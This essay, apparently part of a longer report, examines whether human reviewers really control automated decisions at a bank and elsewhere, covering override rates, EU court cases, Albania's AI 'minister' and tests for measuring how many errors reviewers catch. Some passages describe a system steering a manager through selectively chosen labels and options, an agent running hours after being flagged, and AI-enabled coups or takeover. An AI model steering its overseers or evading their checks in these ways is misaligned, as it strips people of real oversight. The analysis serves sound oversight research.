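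Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users check every step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and approving every step is a poor way to achieve that. The low catch rate among the paid testers makes this view more plausible, since users may lose little protection by giving up approvals that stop so few problems. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which sounds like supervision.

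Other reasons for interrupting have less to do with control. In 17 per cent of cases the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. New users can refuse a step when the tool asks for approval, so they have less need to interrupt. Part of the rise from 5 to 9 per cent may therefore come from experienced users interrupting steps that they would earlier have refused to approve.

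The length of a turn matters too. Suppose a new user's turns contain 5 steps each and an experienced user's contain 20. Interrupting 5 per cent of the short turns means one interruption per 100 steps, while interrupting 9 per cent of the long ones means fewer than one per 200. The experienced user would then intervene less than half as often for the same amount of work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, which limits how much of the result turn length can explain, but that median covers all users.

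The evidence suggests that people don't closely supervise AI agents on long tasks. Jellyfish Research found little supervision in more than 80 per cent of long-running turns in *AI Agent Autonomy*, though Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering work. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. The two companies may define supervision differently.

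People have moved to a different kind of supervision, but nobody has shown that it is better. That would take an experiment in which experienced users watch an agent work and researchers count how many planted errors the users stop in time. Timing matters more in jobs where errors are harder to undo. A programmer can usually reverse a bad change, but a bakery that loses its credit line may miss payroll before anyone interrupts the agent.

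### Choosing from somebody else's list

An approver can have plenty of time and full power to refuse, and still have little control because a machine chose what she sees. When Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason (35 per cent of these stops) is to offer the user a choice between approaches it has drawn up. The user does make a real choice, but if the best approach isn't on the list, she will probably never know.

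Suppose the bank wants to reduce its losses on small loans. The system ranks six policies by expected savings over the next quarter and shows the head of lending the top three, all of which cut lending limits. She picks the one that hurts seasonal businesses least, and the minutes record that she considered three options and rejected two. She might have preferred to hire two people to phone borrowers, which would save more over three years, but the system ranked that policy fifth, so she never saw it.

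A system can also steer the head of lending without telling her anything false, by choosing what to tell her about each case. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed how in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose 100 borrowers have odd-looking figures and 30 of them will default. The head of lending wants to cut a borrower's limit only if the chance of default is at least 50%. She would cut 30 limits if she knew which borrowers would default, and none if she knew only that 30% of them would.

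Now suppose the system labels each borrower either "high risk" or "low risk". It puts the high-risk label on all 30 borrowers who will default and on 30 of the 70 who won't. Borrowers with that label have a 50 per cent chance of defaulting, so she cuts all 60 limits. She knows exactly how the labels work and makes the right decision every time, given what she has been told. Yet she cuts twice as many limits as she would with full information, and whoever designed the labels determined that number. An investigator who checked her override rate, or even interviewed her carefully, would find nothing wrong. The investigator has to find out what information the system had about each borrower but didn't show her.

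She could ask the system for other options, but how readily it changes its recommendation may depend on the subject. In Park's dilemmas, adding business pressure to the prompt changed GPT-5 mini's preferred answer in 7 of 9 cases about third parties' welfare, but in none of 24 about physical safety or honesty. With the trained version of Llama, pressure changed the answer at least once in 2 of the 4 dilemmas where the model's initial preference was weakest, and in none of the 9 where it was strongest. A manager can run a rough version of this test by asking a system the same neutral question twenty times. If it recommends the same option every time, rewording the question probably won't produce a serious case for another.

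Park tested models without any managers present, so the results show which recommendations a manager could get but not what she would do with them. A simple safeguard is to have her write down her own options before she sees the system's. If the two lists differ, somebody can ask why. The exercise would also show whether she can still produce a list herself.

### Managers who overrode the test and hired worse

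A study of hiring suggests that the bank does not necessarily need a head of lending who says no more often. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

After a firm introduced the test, its new employees stayed about 15 per cent longer. Hoffman, Kahn and Li then counted how often each manager made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant the test rated yellow while one rated green was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had been making exceptions because they noticed something in the interview that the test had missed, those employees should have stayed longer.

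Managers care about more than how long someone stays, and might accept a shorter stay from a more productive worker. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign of this trade-off where they had data on output. The jobs were simple and turnover was expensive, so using a hiring test to choose workers may have been easier than using one to choose a surgeon or a finance director.

These managers had real authority, because they had information the test lacked, could refuse its advice, and changed who got the job when they did. But they didn't use that authority well. A firm that took it away would probably get better hires but have less human control over hiring. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the control is for. If its purpose is accuracy, the firm should keep overrides only where they improve results. But the firm may also want someone who can notice that the test is rejecting everybody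 from one neighbourhood, or who can reconsider a decision when an applicant asks, and average tenure doesn't measure either of those.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, however, the combination tended to beat both. An organisation should therefore compare the results of its reviewers' overrides with those of similar cases in which they followed the machine. If the overrides turn out worse, asking for more of them will give the appearance of control while producing more bad decisions.

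### What the law counts as a human decision

European courts have generally required more than a person's signature before they treat a decision as human. Most of the cases concern Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. As the National Law Review summarises it, Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless she consents or another exception applies, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. EU guidelines quoted by Zwenneblog (2022) accept that a decision is not fully automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account, but not if the person's role is purely symbolic.

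The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider facts beyond the software's findings. As described, this is a fairly good review process.

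The court looked for evidence that the process had worked as described. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the drivers had no personal contact with the team in Kraków and no chance to give their side. The court had no example of the team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently, and no figure for how often this happened. TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that a lower court had taken the opposite view.

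The judgment is useful to auditors because Uber lost as much because it lacked records as because it lacked reviewers. A company in its position would need to show who reviewed a case, what they looked at beyond the software's output, and how often they reached a different result. The court also refused to let Uber withhold its reasons as trade secrets. According to the drivers' union, ADCU, Uber later had to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

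In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for suspending drivers over suspected fraud, and for suspending or permanently removing them over low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that received the original complaint, attributes the fine to a complete absence of human intervention. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has since stopped the violations. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says its policies include human reviews. Uber's appeal was still pending in October.

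A company might try to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between one firm's software, which calculates a score, and another firm's employee, who acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that banks decided whom to lend to. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023. According to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the court relied on a finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's application "in almost all cases".

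SCHUFA thus makes how often people follow a machine legally relevant, but that rate is as ambiguous as an override rate. A bank whose staff studied every file and nearly always agreed with the score would have similar statistics to one whose staff never opened a file. The judgment still counts against the head of lending, who rejects nothing in most weeks, so she would need other evidence that the system's limit doesn't determine hers. Article 22 protects only people, so a baker who trades under her own name could invoke it, but a bakery that is a limited company could not. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so its text may have changed.

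The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with looser rules, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may make most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell the person affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". This puts the idea behind the Amsterdam judgment into statute, but regulators and courts still have to work out what counts as "meaningful".

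Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It also lists automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Green's objection applies here, since people who are aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The article also isn't in effect yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

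The Platform Work Directive goes furthest for the workers it covers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app. As a reason for such a rule, they cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

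The directive also covers the power to refuse, which most oversight rules assume reviewers have. Platforms must give the people who oversee automated decisions the competence, training and authority to override those decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A reviewer in Kraków who reinstated more drivers than her manager wanted would have some protection. But EU countries first have to write the directive into national law, and only four did so by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). In the other 23, drivers still have to rely mainly on Article 22 and on whatever evidence they can get about the review.

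## Checking whether the order itself does the hiding

None of these laws depends on the order in which a company automates jobs, so a symbolic review counts as symbolic whether the company replaced its clerks or its directors first. But people who worry about bottom-up automation usually assume that order matters, because a firm that started with its executives would struggle to hide that machines were making its decisions. One way to check this is to compare organisations that automate the same tasks but start at different levels.

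### Three routes to the same department

Three hypothetical banks each start with a small-business lending department of twelve analysts, two team leaders and a head of lending. All three end with software that reads the accounts, sets the limits, assigns the work, settles the hard cases and chooses how much risk to take, while one officer stays on to sign because the regulator wants a responsible person. The first bank automates the analysts' work first and moves up. The second starts with the team leaders, and the third with the head of lending.

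An investigator arriving at the end would find the same signature on the same decisions at all three banks. The order of automation can therefore matter only during the process, or through what the last officer knows. The table shows each bank after its first round of automation.

| | Frontline first | Middle managers first | Executives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software does | Assesses borrowers and sets limits | Hands out files, monitors analysts, settles hard cases | Sets the risk policy and the targets |
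| Staff left, out of 15 | 3 | 13 | 14 |
| Who can notice an error | Team leaders, in the cases the system sends them | Analysts, in every file they handle | Analysts and team leaders, who see what the policy does to borrowers |
| Who can refuse an order | Head of lending and team leaders | Head of lending, and analysts whom software monitors | Analysts and team leaders |
| Who signs | Head of lending | Head of lending | Nobody, or someone the bank appoints to sign |
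| What the board and regulator see | The same head of lending | The same head of lending, fewer managers | A vacancy, or software with a title |
| What borrowers see | Nobody phones any more | The same analyst | The same analyst |

The frontline-first bank has by far the fewest people who could notice or refuse a bad decision. Its borrowers discover the change as soon as they try to explain a bad winter to somebody, but it stays hidden from directors, regulators and investors, who mostly deal with the top of the organisation.

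The bank that automates its middle managers first probably looks the most normal from outside. Borrowers still talk to their analyst, and the board still talks to the head of lending. The analysts know that software manages them, much as drivers on ride-hailing platforms do, but few other people would have a reason to ask who manages them.

Automating executives first would be the hardest order to hide from a board if the bank left the executive's post empty or admitted that software filled it. But the bank might not be able to do either, because Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, and financial regulators generally want named people in senior posts. A bank that automated its head of lending's decisions might therefore hire someone to sign them, and its organisation chart would then look the same as that of the bank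 that automated frontline jobs first.

So the claim that automating jobs in a different order would make the loss of human control easier to see is only partly right. It is true of a bank that openly replaces its executives first, but not of one that starts with middle managers.

### Which kinds of concealment come from starting at the bottom

Titles and signatures stay in place both at the bank that automates frontline jobs first and at the bank that automates middle managers first. They survive because automation hasn't reached the top of either bank, regardless of where it began.

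The same is true of liability. If the law holds the head of lending responsible for every renewal, outsiders tend to assume that she controls them. Liability gives her a good reason to check the system's work if she can, but a reason to keep quiet if she can't, since an executive who tells her regulator that she can't judge the limits she signs may lose her job.

Losing the staff who saw cases at first hand is different, because it happens early only when automation starts at the bottom. Suppose a burst water main closes a shopping street for six weeks. Analysts who phone borrowers would hear about it within days and might leave the shops' limits alone. A system that relies on accounts would detect only a fall in turnover some months later. The head of lending used to learn about such events from the dozen employees she has lost, and she is unlikely to notice that this information is missing.

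Starting at the bottom also removes most of the people who could refuse an order or report a bad one, because most employees work there. Suppose each employee who sees a harmful practice has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. With all 15 staff, the chance that at least one reports it is 54 per cent. It falls to 51 per cent if only the head of lending goes and to 49 per cent if only the team leaders go, but to 14 per cent if the twelve analysts go. Real employees influence each other, and a complaint from a team leader may carry more weight than one from an analyst, but those effects would have to be very large to offset the loss of twelve of the fifteen possible witnesses.

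Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply similar reasoning to armies. An army that relies on AI needs fewer people's cooperation to act, which concentrates power. But its designers can also write permissions into the software, which might constrain a commander more than custom does now. Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups would become easier overall. A bank could similarly program its lending system to require a second signature before anyone cuts limits for a whole trade, and the system would enforce that rule consistently. But someone has to want the rule, and the analysts who might have asked for it have left.

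### Executives who never did the work

The head of lending started out as an analyst, but her bank no longer employs any, so in fifteen years it may have nobody to promote who has worked as one. This effect also depends on the order of automation. A bank that automated its executives first would still train analysts, even if it had no senior jobs to offer them.

Economists have mostly studied this as a problem in the supply of trained people. In Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo's 2025 model of apprenticeship, individual trainees compensate an expert for their training partly by doing simple work for low wages. AI makes that work less valuable to the expert, who then has less reason to teach. In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) study how many trained people an economy produces over time, and whether a workforce that has lost many of its juniors stays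 diamond-shaped, with more people in the middle than at the base.

In their model, firms divide a fixed number of tasks between juniors and more productive seniors. Each period, a junior who is given work learns enough to become a senior with probability q. Juniors leave with probability d<sub>l</sub> and seniors with probability d<sub>h</sub>. The number of seniors holds steady when newly qualified juniors exactly replace the seniors who leave:

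(1 − d<sub>l</sub>) × q × juniors = d<sub>h</sub> × seniors

The long-run number of juniors per senior is therefore d<sub>h</sub> / ((1 − d<sub>l</sub>)q). Productivity doesn't appear in this ratio, so if AI only makes people more productive, the ratio eventually returns to its earlier level.

It may take a while. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of seniors and 20 per cent of juniors leave each year, and that q is 5 per cent. A firm has 90 tasks. Each junior can do one and each senior two, until AI lets each senior do four.

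| | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| When AI arrives | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Five years later | 15 | 29 | 1.9 |
| Long run | 14 | 35 | 2.5 |

The seniors can suddenly do most of the work, so the firm needs only ten juniors. As seniors leave, it has to hire juniors again. Friebel and colleagues find that a large enough shock makes firms swing between the two shapes. A hiring freeze causes a shortage of seniors, which leads to a rush to hire juniors and later to a surplus of seniors. People who start their careers during a freeze become a "lost cohort" with little chance to learn.

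Only a change in how fast juniors learn permanently alters the firm's shape. If AI tripled q to 15 per cent, the firm would need about 0.8 juniors per senior and would remain a diamond. That would be fairly good news, since each junior would become competent sooner. But Friebel and colleagues also cite evidence that students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it but learned less. If q fell by half, the firm would need five juniors per senior to maintain its supply of seniors.

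The model is more reassuring about employment than about control. Firms in it start hiring juniors again because departing seniors leave work undone. In pyramid replacement, AI takes over the seniors' tasks before any work is left undone. The bank's renewals would still go out on Friday if the next head of lending had never read a set of accounts, so the bank would not see her inexperience as a shortage. Although a market can correct a shortage of people who produce something, firms may not even notice that they lack people who could have caught a mistake.

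In IMD's *Danger of the diamond* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the payroll studies of young workers, warns that a diamond-shaped organisation will run short of future leaders. He divides most tasks into asking the right question, carrying out the work and checking the result, and thinks people keep an advantage in asking and checking. He therefore recommends that employers hire young people for those parts and invest more in training them.

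This may underrate how people learn to check. The bank's analysts could tell that a set of accounts looked odd because they had worked through hundreds of ordinary ones. A bank could preserve some of this skill by having trainees handle 5 per cent of renewals without seeing the system's answer. At an hour each, 20 files a week would take about half of one person's time. The bank could also regularly compare the system's limits with a person's, though a senior analyst would need to correct the trainees' answers, which works only while the bank still has one.

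### Have the executives gained the control that their staff lost?

On a rival account, bottom-up automation hides a concentration of human control rather than a loss of it. If the software does exactly what the head of lending wants, she has more control than when twelve analysts interpreted her policy. Fifteen people used to share the decisions she signed, and outsiders may not realise that those decisions are now hers alone.

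Drago and Laine give a general reason to expect this. Rich people and organisations currently struggle to turn money into results because talented people are rare, are hard to judge and often have their own goals. AI that can replace labour has none of these drawbacks for the buyer. A company can copy it freely, pay less for it than for a person, and assign it to dull work. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while workers would lose their main source of leverage. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, compare this to states that live on oil revenue.

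They add that AI can be bought out in this way only within the bounds of its training. Park's experiments with business dilemmas found that some commercial models kept recommending caution whatever pressure the prompt described. An executive with a staff of such models would have employees who obeyed her on most days and wouldn't budge on others, and she wouldn't have chosen when they refused.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the opposite outcome, in which people keep their votes and formal authority but power moves to systems that don't need people to allocate resources. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. Those dates come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data on real institutions, so they show what the argument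 implies but add little evidence that it is true.

Both accounts predict the same organisation chart, payroll and signatures, so these can't show which account is right, and neither can an override rate of zero. The accounts differ over whether executives can change outcomes against the system's recommendation.

The head of lending could find out by picking a result that she wants and the system advises against, such as keeping seasonal bakeries' limits unchanged through the winter. Before giving the order, she would write down which borrowers should be affected and how. A month later, someone would check the bank's ledger directly, since the system's own report would be poor evidence that it had complied.

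If the limits stay up as she predicted, she has real authority over them, and the bank should worry about concentrated power. If they stay up only after the vendor agrees to change a setting, the vendor has a veto. The system might also keep the limits but offset the change elsewhere, such as by demanding repayment sooner, in which case her order has changed the stated limits more than the outcome. Finally, she may have a power she can't use because she can't think of anything she would want to change, which is likely if she has never met a borrower.

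Passing this test doesn't prove that she is fully in control. A system that selects the information she sees can still influence which orders she wants to give, as it did when its "high risk" labels led her to cut twice as many limits. But failing the test would show that she hasn't gained the control her staff lost.

Power might also concentrate in a few people first and pass to machines later. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. A reader's comment on the paper suggests that anyone who tried this would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. The commenter also concedes that if the AI seized a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, that would be evidence that it was following orders. An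 executive who replaces her analysts with AI to get a more obedient department takes a similar risk on a smaller scale. Her control may be real today, but it depends on the system staying obedient, and she has dismissed the people most likely to tell her if it stops.

The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. If the machine has taken over the decisions, the bank should make it easier for the head of lending to overrule it. But if she has taken them over, that change would give her more power, and the bank needs a stronger board, works council or regulator to restrain her. Drago and Laine mention research finding that most countries that discovered oil became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The finding may not apply to banks, but it suggests that staff and directors should secure their rights to object before the automation, while the bank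 still needs the staff.

### Don't firms have every reason to stay in control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of this worry. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread gradually, like earlier inventions, and that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. A bank that lets software lend badly loses its own money, so it already has a reason to supervise the software.

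This is a good argument for expecting some oversight. How much oversight it justifies depends on how often the system errs, how many errors a reviewer catches and how much of the damage falls on the bank. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes and costs $10. When the system wrongly cuts a bakery's credit limit, the bank loses $600 in interest, while the total loss, including the bakery's, is $20,000.

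| Wrong cuts, as a share of renewals | Catch rate | Loss counted per error | Saving per review | Is a $10 review worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 70% | $600 | $16.80 | Yes |
| 4% | 7.5% | $600 | $1.80 | No |
| 1% | 70% | $600 | $4.20 | No |
| 1% | 70% | $20,000 | $140 | Yes |

If the system makes many errors and the reviewer is good at catching them, the bank's self-interest is enough to keep her. If she rarely catches anything, the bank saves money by dismissing her. It also saves money by dismissing her if the system improves, even though she is as good as before and the remaining errors still ruin some bakeries. The bank doesn't bear most of that loss and may never learn of it, because its default figures don't include loans it wrongly refused.

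Even where the incentive works, it protects the bank's results, not any particular person's control. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model also bears the losses from bad projects, but her best choice can still be to approve projects without checking them. A profitable bank could reach the same point without making any mistake its shareholders would recognise.

Drago and Laine answer the sceptics by pointing to competition. They imagine a company trying out an AI system that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than junior staff for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than a junior costs. After a year, the company finds that keeping people involved slows the system down and makes the results worse. A chief executive who likes the staff would still have to let them go, because rivals would let theirs go anyway. On this account, a firm that kept a careful reviewer for the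 sake of the bakeries would eventually lose business to one that didn't.

But competition can also hurt firms that automate too quickly. Drago and Laine themselves expect the few firms that dismiss everyone as soon as such a tool appears to suffer for it, because the early versions will have faults. The sceptics rely on much the same mechanism. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens once the systems are good enough that human review costs more than it saves. At that point, the sceptics' argument depends on courts or regulators making the bank pay for more of the damage it does, and fines like the one Uber received are one way to do that.

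### A minister made of software

Albania has tried something that looks like automating from the top. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a software avatar called Diella as the world's first virtual minister, and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". If putting a machine in a top post makes the transfer of power obvious, Albania should be one of the easiest places to find out what the machine decides.

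Diella, Albania's AI minister, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that it was technically still a chatbot in February 2026, and quotes an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who knew of no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted that the government had promised Diella's decisions would be auditable, but hadn't fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

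Even Diella's title of "minister" is doubtful. According to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*, President Bajram Begaj avoided describing the role as a ministerial post, and analysts said the authority for Diella's "creation and functioning" lay with Rama. Rama called Diella an AI instrument at the United Nations in September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), and that description seems more accurate than "minister".

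Diella's role may have grown since then. On 17 November 2026, the avatar presented a new system of centralised government purchasing in a video message, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) adds that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. Rama says that everything passes through Diella, according to Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026), but that doesn't establish who makes the decisions. Officials could still write the criteria, score the bids and pick the winner, or Diella could do all of that and leave the officials to sign.

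There is some evidence that Diella has made a difference. Charter 97 (2026) cites a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they still considered Albania's overall compliance with EU standards problematic. The improvement could be real even if Diella decides nothing, because software that makes every bidder fill in the same form already leaves less room for favours.

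For now, the people who run the system probably have more authority than the system does. Diella belongs to the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which also manages the state's databases, IT systems and procurement processes. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director, though nobody had been indicted by August. It also reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation was still open on Diella's first anniversary in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

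Albania's case is the reverse of the head of lending's, because the software has the title and people seem to make the choices. The avatar, which told parliament it has no personal ambitions, could be very useful to an official pursuing their own interests, because losing bidders may suspect the algorithm instead of the official.

Diella's title did attract attention. Opposition politicians banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate, reporters asked experts who was really deciding, and the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses sued the government. No lending system at a mid-sized bank has ever had that much scrutiny, so openly putting a machine at the top does seem to make people ask the right question. More than a year later, they still didn't have a clear answer. To answer it, an investigator would need records of a few contested tenders that show who wrote the award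 criteria, whether Diella ranked the bids, and whether any official changed the ranking.

AI systems with less impressive titles can have more discretion. In 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Anthropic's employees talked Claude into giving them discounts. Nobody had to approve each discount first, so Claude had more demonstrable control over the shop's prices than Albania's AI minister has over public contracts.

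## Signals that decisions are drifting to machines

Claude's shop lost money, which gave people a reason to look at how it set prices. A bank can hand lending decisions to a system and stay profitable, so its directors need other ways to notice that authority is drifting to the system. The override rate is the number they are most likely to have, but it is a poor guide to this drift.

The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often she rejects a recommendation that was right:

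Override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × wrongful overrides

"Wrongful overrides" here means the share of correct recommendations that she rejects. Suppose three banks each process 1,000 renewals.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 8% | 80% | 0% |
| Correct renewals rejected | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
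| Wrong renewals that go through | 92 | 2 | 10 |

Bank 1 has almost no human check and Bank 2 has a good one. Bank 3 would do better without its reviewer.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If it halves in a year, the system may be making half as many errors, or the reviewer may be catching half as many. Both can happen together, because people tend to check less as a system improves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it. The comparison is less useful when the reviewer does override, since they may be rejecting correct decisions and missing the errors.

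The bank could estimate her catch rate by having someone redo files without seeing the system's answers. Suppose she rejects 30 of 1,000 renewals, and redoing those 30 shows that the system was wrong on 24. Redoing 200 of the 970 she approved turns up four more errors, which suggests about 19 among the 970. She then caught roughly 24 of 43 errors, or 56 per cent. But at an hour per file, this takes 230 hours, and the estimate still depends heavily on the four errors found in the sample.

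### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A seeded-error test takes less work because the tester already knows which files are wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites two precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples without knowing the right results.

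At the bank, someone outside the lending department could build files around errors the system has made and mix them into the Friday queue. The bank would hold these files so that an approved error did not reach a borrower. Planting four a week would give the bank 52 in a quarter. If the head of lending stops 26 of them, her catch rate is 50 per cent, give or take about 14 points. If the bank planted only ten and she stopped five, her true rate could be from about 19 to 81 per cent. The tester should also add some correct files that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by rejecting everything unusual.

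A low score is a false alarm if the planted "errors" are judgment calls. Two people who know the work should independently confirm that each one is an error before it goes into the queue.

High scores need more caution because reviewers look harder when they suspect a test. People are also worse at finding rare things, which *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time AI saves, calls the low-prevalence effect. If four of the 400 real renewals are wrong, planting four more errors doubles the number the reviewer could find, which may keep her more alert. Ghanem recommends planting errors partly for this reason, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the bank keeps planting them.

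Errors that a tester invents may also be easier to spot than the system's own. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the system's errors by her miss rate on independently planted errors. If she misses 60 per cent of the system's errors and 20 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the test has greatly overstated how well she catches the system's errors. One possible cause is that she reads the system's answer first and adopts its assumptions.

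Testing reviewers is a more reliable way to learn how well they do than asking them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific work under review.

### Time spent on each file

The bank's software probably already records when a reviewer opens a file and when she decides. The bank can compare those times with the minimum a competent person needs to read a file. To estimate that minimum, it can have two or three people carefully review twenty files containing planted errors and take the fastest time at which they still find the errors. If that is ten minutes per file, the head of lending can review at most 30 files in her five hours, but she approves 400.

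A short decision time can rule out a proper review, but a long one can't confirm it, since the reviewer may have left the file open while she was at lunch. A short time can also be a false alarm, because she may have read the accounts on paper the day before, or nothing in the file may have changed since last year. The bank should therefore look mainly at how fast she approves large changes to a limit.

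How long people take to act on a warning also matters. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. They also point out that warnings could easily swamp a small team. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 warnings would take almost two years to clear, although a company could presumably review them faster in an emergency.

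### Whose answer survives a disagreement

If a reviewer writes down her own answer before she sees the system's, the bank can compare it with the final decision. Suppose a team leader does this for 100 renewals, and her limit differs from the system's in 35 of them. After seeing the system's limits, she makes the final decisions, keeping her own limit in 4 of the 35 cases and switching to the system's in 31.

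Her blind judgement matched the outcome in 69 of the 100 files, but that figure overstates her influence because she and the system agreed in 65 of them. Where they disagreed, the outcome matched her judgement about 11 per cent of the time.

The 35 disagreements aren't alarming in themselves, because two experienced people in the bank's inventory disagreed at the same rate, proposing different limits for 7 files out of 20. An organisation needs to know how often its people disagree with each other before it can interpret any disagreement with a machine. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, included a pilot to measure how far clinicians agree on single decisions, in which ten annotators rated the same 50 errors.

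The team leader may also have switched for good reasons, such as a late payment she had overlooked. Raters in the same clinical audit aren't told which system produced each decision, and the bank could likewise give the 35 files to another expert without saying whose limit is whose. If that expert mostly prefers the system's limits, the team leader was right to defer. Real authority has still moved to the system, but the bank may accept that.

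### How many cases reach a person

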